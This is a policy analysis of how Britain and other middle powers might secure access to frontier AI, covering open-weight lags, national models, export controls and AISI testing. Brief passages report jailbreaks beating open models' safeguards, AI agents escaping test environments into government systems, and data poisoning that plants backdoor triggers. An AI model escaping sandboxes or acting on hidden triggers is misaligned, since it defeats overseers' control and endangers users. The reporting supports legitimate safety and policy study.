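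Published methods also help the leaders. DeepSeek has described techniques that reduce the memory and computation its models need, and American companies can read the same papers. Epoch AI therefore doubts that shared knowledge does much to close a tenfold gap in compute.

A follower can also start from someone else's open weights and pay only for post-training. According to Moonshot's launch post, Kimi K3.1 Pro is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which raised its score on Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks from 55.95% to 61.2%. A British team with enough chips could now post-train Kimi K3.1 Pro further, since its weights came out on 4 November 2026. But the team would depend on other companies for the next base model, and they sometimes change their minds about publishing weights. Meta argued publicly for open models in 2024 and later backed away from them.

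Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, works even when the stronger model is closed. It also needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models shows that the size of the student model matters a lot. R1 is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network. The parameters in that part, called active parameters, determine most of the cost of running the model.

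| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distilled models can also do better on well-known tests than in general use. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge. A model usually has to practise by trial and error to work reliably over many steps, so the follower still needs chips for reinforcement learning. The teacher's owner can also keep its best models to itself. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

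A follower could overtake the leaders only through original research, and the leaders have more chips for experiments and pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. The fourth premise is therefore strong if Britain wants to lead in capability, but much weaker for a country that would settle for being some months behind.

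### How far behind open-weight models are

By Raschka's measure, the lag between open-weight and closed models shrinks when a strong new open-weight model is released, then grows by a day every day until the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and the lag reached 93 days by 3 December only because another 29 days had passed. Other major open-weight models were further behind at launch. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175.

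Public tests probably understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4–6 months behind on public ones but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune models for public tests, and the test questions can leak into training data. A country that plans to rely on open-weight models should expect a lag closer to six months than to two.

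### Office work and cyber defence

Open models are good enough for much office work, such as drafting a letter or summarising a file. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured in hours of human work. It puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed model in its comparison manages tasks of about 12 hours. Given how fast closed models have improved, the lag means open models can handle tasks a little over half as long. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to gain ground in repetitive automation, where price matters more than small differences in capability. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5.

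How capable a model needs to be for cyber defence depends on what attackers can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of two Chinese models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. The better one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it on the short tasks. On the networks, where it had to plan and carry out a long attack, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI had measured gaps of 6–10 months through most of 2025.

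Defenders can use that gap to repair software before attackers get the same capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had strong capabilities of the same kind. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64–100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison, but other tests also suggest that the danger is real. In one described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks for six releases, at roughly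 $1,000 each.

Defenders who had only open-weight models would lose their head start and face attackers with the same models or better ones. A self-hosted model would still be useful in an emergency. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. But some developers deliberately weaken their models' cyber skills. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This may also make the model less useful for finding weaknesses in one's own systems.

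### What national models have achieved

Mistral is probably the most successful commercial developer in a middle power. It trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. The model has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active. Three months earlier the company had raised €1.7 billion, most of it from ASML. Mistral has given France a serious supplier of open-weight models, though not the best one.

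South Korea's government has organised a contest to build a national AI model. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the project began in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of leading models. The government selected five teams and has since cut them to three, led by LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage. SK Telecom's latest model has 688 billion parameters, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* (안 and 서, 2026).

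The government eliminated the team with the best test results. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that the start-up Motif scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of Upstage at 37, SK Telecom at 35 and LG at 31. But benchmarks counted for only 40 points out of 100, and the ministry judged Motif's model less usable than the others. These criteria are better suited to choosing a model for public services than to pursuing the frontier.

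Even a score of 47 was some way below the target. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 in October, and 95% of that is about 55. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a free Chinese model, scored 55, so it had roughly reached the standard that South Korea was paying its companies to pursue. This comparison is approximate, because a percentage of an index score is a crude measure and the Korean results date from August.

The state's contribution has been modest. Each remaining team gets around 1,000 GPUs for six months, worth about 40 billion won (roughly $28 million), according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). If these are Nvidia's B200s, which are a little over twice as fast as H100s, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations in six months at 40% utilisation. That is 3% of the compute used in the frontier run priced earlier.

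South Korea's government now wants to spend far more. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate frontier programme will start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.2 billion), enough to run the one-gigawatt British developer for around ten weeks. The older contest is due to choose two finalists in February, although officials have discussed whether to hold its final evaluation.

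Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, with 70 billion parameters in its larger version. Training it took about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 an hour and occupy all of Isambard-AI for six to seven weeks. Apertus was roughly as capable as Meta's Llama 3 models of 2024, so it was more than a year behind when it came out. But the Swiss team also published the training data and code. Mozilla found that none of the 16 notable open-weight releases it examined came with the full data recipe.

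Cosine's Lumen Sovereign is the main British attempt under way. DWF's *AI safety and sovereignty* says it is being trained only in the UK. The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE* reports that Cosine is building it from scratch, using data on more than 30 kinds of regulated work, such as money-laundering investigations and legal document review. Cosine wants to deploy it by the end of 2026. The specialised data could make it good at these tasks even if it is a weak general model.

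| Attempt | Main source of money | Size or scope | Cost or compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, France | private investors | 675 billion parameters, 41 billion active | 3,000 H200s | commercial product, behind the best Chinese models |
| National contest, South Korea | state provides chips to companies | up to 688 billion parameters (SK Telecom) | about $28 million in chips per team for six months | index scores of 31–47 in August 2026 |
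| Apertus, Switzerland | public | 70 billion parameters | about $12 million for the training run | over a year behind, with open data |
| Lumen Sovereign, UK | private, with public chip time | over 30 kinds of regulated work | up to 1 million GPU-hours from the Sovereign AI programme | due by the end of 2026 |

### The CETaS roadmap

CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre, published a more cautious plan for Britain in November 2026. The plan proposes a medium-sized open-weight model, with a first version in late 2027. It also proposes that critical services have two AI suppliers, that their operators test fallbacks, and that key firms receive protected status.

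Britain could afford to train a smaller national model. Training one with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 8.4 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. The final run would cost $17 million and take about nine weeks on Isambard-AI. If experiments and other research raised the total to between four and ten times that amount, as they did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the model would cost $70–170 million.

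It is less clear what the model would add. By late 2027, Kimi K3.1 Pro will have been free to download for a year. Moonshot puts it in the 3-trillion-parameter class, so its weights take up about 3 terabytes at one byte each. Each Isambard-AI chip has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy would need at least 32 chips, or perhaps 40 to leave room for users' conversations. At $2 per chip-hour, 40 chips would cost about $700,000 a year, and many people could use that copy at once.

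Hosting a foreign model also removes the risk of a cut-off, because nobody abroad can switch off weights on a British computer. Stan reported that the Turing Institute's George Williamson worries about such a cut-off. AISI adds that users can keep their data private and that the developer cannot change or withdraw the model. Some businesses are already moving AI back onto their own premises, according to James Drayson of the British company Locai Labs in Computer Weekly's *OpenUK calls for a UK version of the Linux Foundation*.

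The biggest advantage of a British model would be trustworthiness. Someone could tamper with a foreign model's training so that it behaves normally until it meets a secret trigger. In 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Turing Institute found that about 250 malicious documents could plant such a trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Testers may not find a trigger if they don't know what to look for. British developers would at least know what data they had used, although outsiders could still plant documents on the websites they collected it from. That knowledge may justify using a model a year or more behind the frontier in intelligence agencies or nuclear facilities, but probably not for summarising planning applications.

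Training a model would also preserve skills that Britain might need if companies stopped publishing weights. Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it. After such a ban, Britain would keep the models it had already downloaded but would need people who could improve them. The Tony Blair Institute's *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* proposes a national open-source AI laboratory, which could maintain these skills without training every model from scratch. The laboratory could adapt the best foreign weights for most purposes and train a smaller British model for the most sensitive work. This looks like better value than building one medium-sized model to serve everyone.

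The roadmap's other proposals would be useful with or without a British model. Two suppliers protect a hospital if one company fails, but if both are American, a single order from Washington could stop both. One supplier's model should therefore be able to run on hardware in Britain. The hospital also needs to test switching between models before an emergency, because instructions and software written for one often work badly with another. Protected status could stop another sale like DeepMind's. However, investors pay less for shares they may not be able to sell to the highest bidder, so the government might have to replace some of the lost private investment.

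### Sharing the cost of a frontier model

Pooling budgets challenges the second premise, that Britain cannot pay. The UK, France, Germany, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together produce about $22.6 trillion a year, of which the UK accounts for roughly 17.5%. If each paid in proportion to its output, Britain's share would be as follows:

| What the seven countries pay for | Total for the year | Share of their combined output | UK payment |
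|---|---|---|---|
| One rented gigawatt, first year | $16 billion | 0.07% | £2.0 billion |
| Matching the half of OpenAI's 2026 compute that may go to research, plus $3 billion for staff and other costs | $28 billion | 0.12% | £3.6 billion |
| The gigawatt project in its third year, if rent grows 70% a year | $41 billion | 0.18% | £5.2 billion |
| The same, if rent triples each year | $120 billion | 0.53% | £15.3 billion |

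The seven countries could afford the first three rows. Britain's payment in the second row would equal about 18% of its public research budget, which would be painful but possible. So cost alone does not rule out a joint frontier developer, at least for a few years. Getting seven governments to agree, and to keep agreeing as the bill rises, would be much harder than finding the money.

The European Union's AI gigafactories are the nearest thing to such a project. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for four very large data centres, each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and in April it changed the number to as many as five. At Epoch AI's construction costs, €20 billion (about $23 billion) would buy 0.6 gigawatts of capacity, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and companies and researchers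 across the continent would share it. The plan also doesn't choose a developer to build a frontier model on the computers it provides.

Europe's joint spending on the models themselves is far smaller. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for European languages, began in 2025 with €37.4 million for 20 organisations, or less than €2 million each on average. If the money for a frontier model were split the same way, no partner would have enough chips to train it.

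A frontier developer would need most of its chips under one management, and preferably at a few large sites. Supporters of a joint project often cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where member states pay roughly according to their national income and each has one vote on the governing council. CERN's budget is around $1.6 billion a year, a tenth of the first-year cost of the gigawatt. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the machine started in 2008. At least two generations of AI chips would become obsolete during a 14-year project.

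The choice of host country would be awkward for Britain. France has plentiful nuclear power and Canada has hydroelectricity, while British data centres can wait years for a grid connection, so the UK might pay £2 billion a year for machines in another country. It would have a better claim to the research laboratory, because London already has many experienced researchers. A thousand researchers at $350,000 each would cost $350 million, about 2% of the first-year bill. But the organisation would have to pay far more than normal public-sector rates, and it could not offer shares like those that make some employees of private developers rich.

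Member states can share a model more easily than a collider, because each can keep a copy of the weights. This would protect them if the host government cut off access, but each extra copy would increase the risk of theft. Publishing the weights would give the same benefit to countries that had paid nothing, so governments might prefer to wait for others to build the model. If the members kept the weights secret and sold access, they would need customers, and their developer would compete with Mistral and other companies that some members want to support.

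Airbus faced similar rivalries and survived them. The British government withdrew from the project in 1969, before the first aircraft flew, and a British company stayed only as a wing supplier. Britain rejoined as a partner ten years later and still makes the wings. Airbus first delivered more aircraft in a year than Boeing in 2003, more than three decades after its founding. It had time to catch up partly because an airliner can stay on sale for decades, whereas a rival may overtake an AI model within months.

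## Access to foreign models and bargaining power

Whether or not a joint developer succeeds, the UK and other middle powers will depend on American companies for the most capable models for at least the next few years. Twice in 2026, most of these countries had no access to the best model. In April its developer chose who could use it, and in June the US government ordered the same developer to cut off foreigners' access.

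### What access parity means

Access parity means that a model goes on sale in the other country at the same time and on the same terms as in the US. In its essay, Forethought also asks for comparable access for allied armed forces. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, expects small differences between models to matter a great deal once everybody uses AI. High-frequency traders, for example, already pay heavily to save microseconds.

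A country can lose access to foreign models because of price, company policy or a government order. A remedy for one may not help with the others. Leicht proposed most of the remedies in this section.

| Cause | What happens | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Price | the developer raises its rates or keeps its best model for dearer contracts | software and data centres that can run several developers' models |
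| Company policy | the developer picks its customers, or keeps scarce chips for its own training runs and home market | inference from several companies and countries, and some domestic compute |
| Government order | the developer's government forbids it to serve foreigners | secure domestic data centres for national-security work, and a weaker developer in an allied country |

Countries can't stockpile AI as they can oil, so a cut in supply affects customers immediately. Leicht accepts that no importer can rule out a complete cut-off. But running an entire economy on domestic models and chips as a precaution would cost enough to bankrupt a country before any emergency occurred.

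### Claude Mythos and the chosen few

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on sale, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to give the model to organisations that would use it to repair important software. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026), the recipients were 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and more than 40 others that Anthropic did not name. The US government and AISI, which tested the model, also had access. Anthropic offered the European Union access only after talks, and most other governments and central banks got no access.

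Anthropic technically maintained access parity, since nobody could buy Mythos in the US either. But the American banks among the partners could start fixing their systems while most foreign banks could not. A useful parity agreement would therefore have to cover ordinary sales and also reserve places for allies in restricted releases.

The UK did better than most countries because it had a public body whose tests were useful to Anthropic. But evaluating a model is different from using it to repair British hospitals' computers. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that attention to frontier models may distract from basic protections such as proper authentication. A hospital that neglects these would remain easy to attack even if it had Mythos.

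### The order of 12 June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Soon afterwards, Anthropic gave officials a preview of Claude Mythos 5, its next model, and released Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public.

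Within days there were reports that users could get round Fable's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. According to *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from using either model, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The ban covered foreigners living in the US as well as abroad. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* adds that Anthropic could not have obeyed the order as written without firing its foreign employees.

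The department let a limited set of vetted users use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day, 19 days after the order. American export controls had previously applied to chips and chipmaking machines, but never to the use of a frontier model. The research firm Gartner, quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), said no government had ever blocked a model that customers were already using.

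The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. The United Arab Emirates was hosting an enormous American data-centre project, and Britain had a technology agreement with Washington, but neither got an exemption for its citizens. Afterwards an Emirati official told Axios, in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), that trusted partners should be involved in such decisions. In the same weeks, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Washington had just made a supplier cut off its allies, even though, under an American government memo, no supplier should be able to cut the US off from AI it relies on.

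Such orders harm the US. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that this one labelled allies as adversaries and undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI around the world. That may make officials more careful next time. But Leicht told Axios that no other country, including China, was close enough to the US in data centres or chip production to make Washington reconsider. HSF Kramer says the order ended quickly because Anthropic cooperated with officials, and does not mention pressure from allies.

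### A licensing system that allies cannot read

The administration reportedly finished the details of its voluntary scheme in early August but did not publish them. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) says outsiders do not know which models the scheme covers, who may see its rules, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that much of its testing depends on.

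*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one does, because developers now know what may happen if they refuse a request. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. It got approval for a general launch in July. The think tank often criticises Trump, but OpenAI itself announced that the government had made the request.

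The Commerce Department can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department does not have to write a general rule first, so an allied government may have nothing to comment on or challenge. Legion, a legal technology company, sued over the June order because its Canadian teams had lost access. A court could help with a long ban, but few cases would finish within 19 days.

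Axios reports that Anthropic planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries once the controls ended. Allies' access therefore improved in the summer, but the Commerce Department can still withdraw it. Chatham House concluded in July that a British strategy based only on closeness to the US looked less and less sensible.

### Four strategies and the case for keeping options open

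*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper published four months before the order, describes four approaches for countries that want more control over AI without building everything themselves.

| Approach | What the country does | Example | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | becomes indispensable in one part of the supply chain | the Netherlands, with ASML | large investments in a niche that may lose its value |
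| Align | commits to one superpower in return for favourable access | United Arab Emirates | little room to manoeuvre if the superpower changes its priorities |
| Share | pools money, rules and bargaining power with other countries | European Union | slow decisions and members with different interests |
| Hedge | combines several foreign suppliers with selected domestic systems | Japan | skilled staff, complicated purchasing and suspicion from all sides |

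Chatham House had called alignment with one superpower a bet that it would stay both willing and able to provide access. The UAE had made that bet from a strong position and still lost two models overnight because of the June order. Hedging would have worked better, because an organisation that also had contracts with Google and OpenAI, and had tested its software with their models, could have switched the same day. But a similar order to every American developer would have left it with open-weight models and weaker suppliers.

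Britain has tried some of each of the four approaches. Its agreements with American companies are a form of alignment, while its Sovereign AI programme is an attempt to specialise. The Bennett School (2026) gives the programme's investment in Isomorphic Labs as an example, since it builds on British strength in drug design. Vietnam has chosen a more modest niche and wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing services from 1% to 8% in ten years. Spreading effort over all four approaches may be prudent, but Chatham House advises countries that specialise to concentrate on one or two niches.

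Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes "modular sovereignty", which roughly combines sharing and hedging. Countries would pool whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each kept control of how its own hospitals, railways and power grids use the results. They would still buy American AI and adapt Chinese open-weight models, but would try to ensure that no single supplier could stop their most important services.

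The proposal relies heavily on government purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, while the EU and its members have offered up to €10 billion for AI gigafactories. If governments promised to buy a set amount from suppliers in the group, those suppliers could borrow against the contracts. International trade rules restrict such favouritism, with exceptions for national security.

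Brookings admits that the plan would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most plausible European and national sources offer tens of billions. The plan would also leave important dependencies in place. Brookings suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, which plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. An American export order could stop their delivery too. Brookings wants to begin with Europe, Japan and South Korea and lists the UK among countries that could join over time, so Britain cannot assume that others will wait for it to lead.

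### Hosting data centres in return for access

Leicht favours trading compute for access. A middle power would build data centres quickly and offer their capacity to American AI companies, which would promise access parity in return.

The bargain works only if the companies need what the country offers. They need more computing power, as Anthropic's costly short-term contracts show, but Britain is badly placed to supply it because its electricity is expensive and grid connections take a long time. A one-gigawatt site running at full power all year would use nearly 3% of the country's electricity and compete with households and other businesses for grid capacity. If it opened in 2030, it would provide a small part of the leading developers' computing power, and Norway or the Gulf states could offer cheaper electricity sooner.

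The companies must also be able to keep their promise. An export order would override the clause on access, because no sensible contract requires a company to break its own country's law. Leicht anticipates this and recommends dealing with companies instead of the US government. A tariff dispute can derail an agreement between governments, and the UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, which Leicht otherwise praises, has stalled. Companies with billions of dollars invested in allied countries would have a reason to lobby Washington for exemptions from such an order.

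That lobbying could soften a rule that takes months to draft, but it would be much less useful within 90 minutes. It also depends on the company's relationship with the president, and Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department in court when the June order arrived. Nine days before the order, Chatham House had warned that aligning with a superpower, including by building AI infrastructure, does not guarantee access to the best models in a crisis.

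If Britain lost access to the American model, the chips would still be in the country. The American company could delete its model remotely, but Parliament could pass an emergency law to take over the data centre. A gigawatt of chips could then run thousands of copies of an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The US government would probably retaliate, as it would if Britain seized DeepMind, so this is a last resort. Contracts can secure the ordinary benefits of hosting more easily. They can reserve part of the data centre for British customers, so that they still have capacity when chips are scarce, and fix prices for several years.

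### Helping the US in return for guarantees

Forethought's essay proposes a much larger exchange. Middle powers would help the US stay ahead of China, and in return the US would guarantee them continued access to frontier AI and the military technology that comes from it.

The proposal assumes that the US needs this help. It does need help with chips, because the most advanced ones come from Taiwanese factories that use Dutch machines and Japanese materials, and many of them need South Korean memory. Britain contributes much less to that supply chain. It can offer intelligence, military support and diplomatic backing, but it already gives the US most of this without asking for access to AI in return.

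Access must also be enough to keep the allies prosperous. The essay argues that it could be, because AI creates value only when combined with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the US. Companies that invent general-purpose technologies have often kept only a small share of the gains. The argument is reasonable as long as several AI developers compete on price. It would fail if one developer pulled far ahead, or if the US used AI and robots to build the factories it now lacks.

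The allies would also need an alternative if Washington refused. According to the essay, the only sensible one is to side with China, for example by selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. British ministers could hardly make that threat believable, because the Royal Navy's nuclear missiles come from a pool that the US maintains and British intelligence agencies share much of their work with American ones. China also already publishes the weights of its strong models, so Britain can use them without changing sides.

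The hardest part is making the guarantee last, because a US with superintelligence might no longer need anyone's help. The essay suggests ways for allies to enforce the deal later. They might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if access ended. Or the US might build its AI to refuse any order to crush its allies, perhaps for a limited period such as two years. The essay concedes that a binding version would require the US to permanently hand political and military power to AI, and would be extremely hard for outsiders to check. No American government is likely to accept either condition while it is ahead.

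A modest version of the idea is more practical. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* recommends that Britain make its continued access to foreign models serve the interests of both Washington and the AI companies, while also preparing to lose it. For example, AISI's access to Mythos gave Anthropic an expert evaluation and Britain early knowledge of a serious threat.

### When a chokepoint gives leverage

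A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that others need and cannot quickly replace. Owning one helps a country only if its government can control the supply and withholding it would hurt the other side before retaliation became unbearable at home.

The strongest case is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the tiny patterns on advanced chips. A rival would need many years to develop its own. The Dutch government licenses exports of the machines and has kept them out of China since 2019, but largely because of American pressure, so Dutch control over them has mostly served American policy.

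Using ASML's lithography machines as leverage against the US would be difficult. Their light sources come from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego, and American rules cover some foreign equipment made with American technology. Machines already in factories would keep producing chips until they needed parts or repairs. The first customers to suffer would be in Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips and would belong in any sensible middle-power coalition.

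Arm gives Britain much less bargaining power. *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), a speech by the then technology secretary, describes Arm's processor architecture as the most widely used on earth. But if ministers blocked future designs, American companies could keep using the ones they have and would feel the effects only over several years, whereas the Commerce Department cut off Fable in an afternoon. In 2022, Arm reportedly held back its fastest server designs from Chinese customers because it expected Britain and the US to refuse export licences. Chinese companies have since had even more reason to invest in RISC-V, a free standard.

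Using a chokepoint encourages customers to find alternatives. In 2019, during a political dispute, Japan tightened its controls on three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea funded domestic production and found other suppliers, and Japan's sales of one of the chemicals, hydrogen fluoride, fell sharply. China was more successful in October 2025, when it announced broad restrictions on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. Within three weeks, the US agreed to suspend a new export rule in exchange for a pause in China's restrictions. But China could withstand American retaliation far better than the Netherlands or Britain, and Western governments responded by investing more in other sources of rare earths.

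Partly for this reason, Brookings advises middle powers not to use their supply positions to apply pressure. It prefers making the mutual dependence more visible, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. A country also has to keep the companies that give it this position. Chatham House recommends giving governments powers to block foreign purchases of strategically important AI businesses, and calls the sale of DeepMind a cautionary tale.

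### Can middle powers bargain together?

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for cooperation at Davos in January 2026. As RUSI's *Tech sovereignty and the UK in the world today* recalls, he described a "rupture in the world order" in which the most powerful states use economic ties to coerce others. He proposed forming a different coalition for each issue, from countries with enough in common to act. This suits AI because the countries that make chip equipment are not always those that are good at testing models. Hague (2026), a former British foreign secretary, takes up the idea but also wants middle powers to build their own sovereign power.

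Kendall applied similar thinking to Britain in a speech at RUSI on 28 April, six weeks before the American order. Kendall called for Britain and its partners to invest jointly in parts of the AI industry where they have an advantage, and to work together more on security. The proposal followed the example of the Quantum Development Group, in which 13 countries cooperate on quantum technology. Kendall also insisted that none of this should weaken the relationship with the US.

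The existing partnerships mentioned in the speech were small or general. One with Germany included a £6 million quantum project, while those with France, Canada and Japan covered broad areas of technology. None would give Britain a model or a legal right to one. The functions of Kendall's department moved to other parts of government in July, so other ministers must now carry out the plan.

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says middle powers increasingly recognise that they need to cooperate, and argues that the UK should promote that cooperation. Britain has useful advantages, including AISI and good relations with most of these countries, but is less well placed to organise joint purchasing. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* notes that Canada was the first non-EU country to join the EU's €150 billion defence-buying programme,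 and argues that Britain and Canada both lack scale on their own.

Each member would be tempted to leave the group for a private deal. Leicht thinks an allied project to build a frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, but doubts it will happen, partly because the UK, Japan and South Korea may prefer their own arrangements with Washington. The US could also stop such a project from buying Nvidia chips or using American coding agents. To prevent that, members might have to threaten to withhold ASML's machines or South Korean memory, so the Dutch and South Koreans would bear most of the risk.

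The US government may make even looser coalitions harder. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, that would tell partner countries they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a club of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

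Broader talks on AI safety, such as those Krasodomski wants Britain to lead through the G20, need both superpowers, but middle powers can make some demands without them. The simplest would be to jointly ask Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to reserve a fixed number of places in any future restricted release for hospitals, banks and power companies in every participating country. In return, those countries could share what they learned about the model's flaws and the software it had helped them repair. The US government could still forbid the arrangement, but no country would have to give up its own deal with Washington to join.

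## Safety research and the testing of frontier models

AISI's early access to Claude Mythos makes testing the strongest British example for the fifth premise, that the UK can lead in something other than building frontier models. Britain can easily afford to test models, but it is less certain that American companies will keep supplying them or act on what the testers find.

### Why testing costs so little

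Testers start with a model that someone else has paid to develop. They write tasks, run the model on each one several times and score the results. They have to pay for inference, but not for a training run or the failed experiments behind it. In AISI's longest exercise with Mythos, the model could use up to 100 million tokens in each of ten attempts, or a billion in all. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $50,000, compared with $700 million for the frontier training run priced earlier.

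Testers can also use the same tasks on many models. AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models by mid-2026, according to DSIT (2026). But tasks become less useful as models improve. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. Once every new model can complete a task, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous.

The main expense is therefore people who can keep inventing harder tests. They need to know enough about hacking or virology to write tasks whose answers are not on the internet, and to tell whether a model solved a task or found a loophole.

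Testers also need secure facilities. A hacking exercise requires an isolated network, because the model might otherwise attack real computers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that AI agents have already broken out of test environments and got into government systems. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon involve knowledge that governments keep secret. A public body has an advantage here because it can work with the intelligence agencies more easily than a university or start-up.

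AISI's share of Britain's public supercomputers is enough to run open-weight models and do research. To test a closed model, it needs the developer's permission, which it cannot buy.

### AISI's staff, pay and budget

AISI has a little over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT and the AI minister's speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people.

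The government allotted AISI £240 million in its June 2025 Spending Review, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported. Spread over three or four years, that is £60–80 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* announced another £120 million in October 2026. Together, the two sums are about $490 million, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every five days, on average, in the third quarter.

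Ministers often quote larger figures. The Prime Minister's Office says the October Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If AISI's £120 million is part of that, as seems likely, it is 24% of the total. The share for testing must be smaller, because AISI also does research and works on technical standards. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported a total of more than £700 million, but that includes support for British technology firms.

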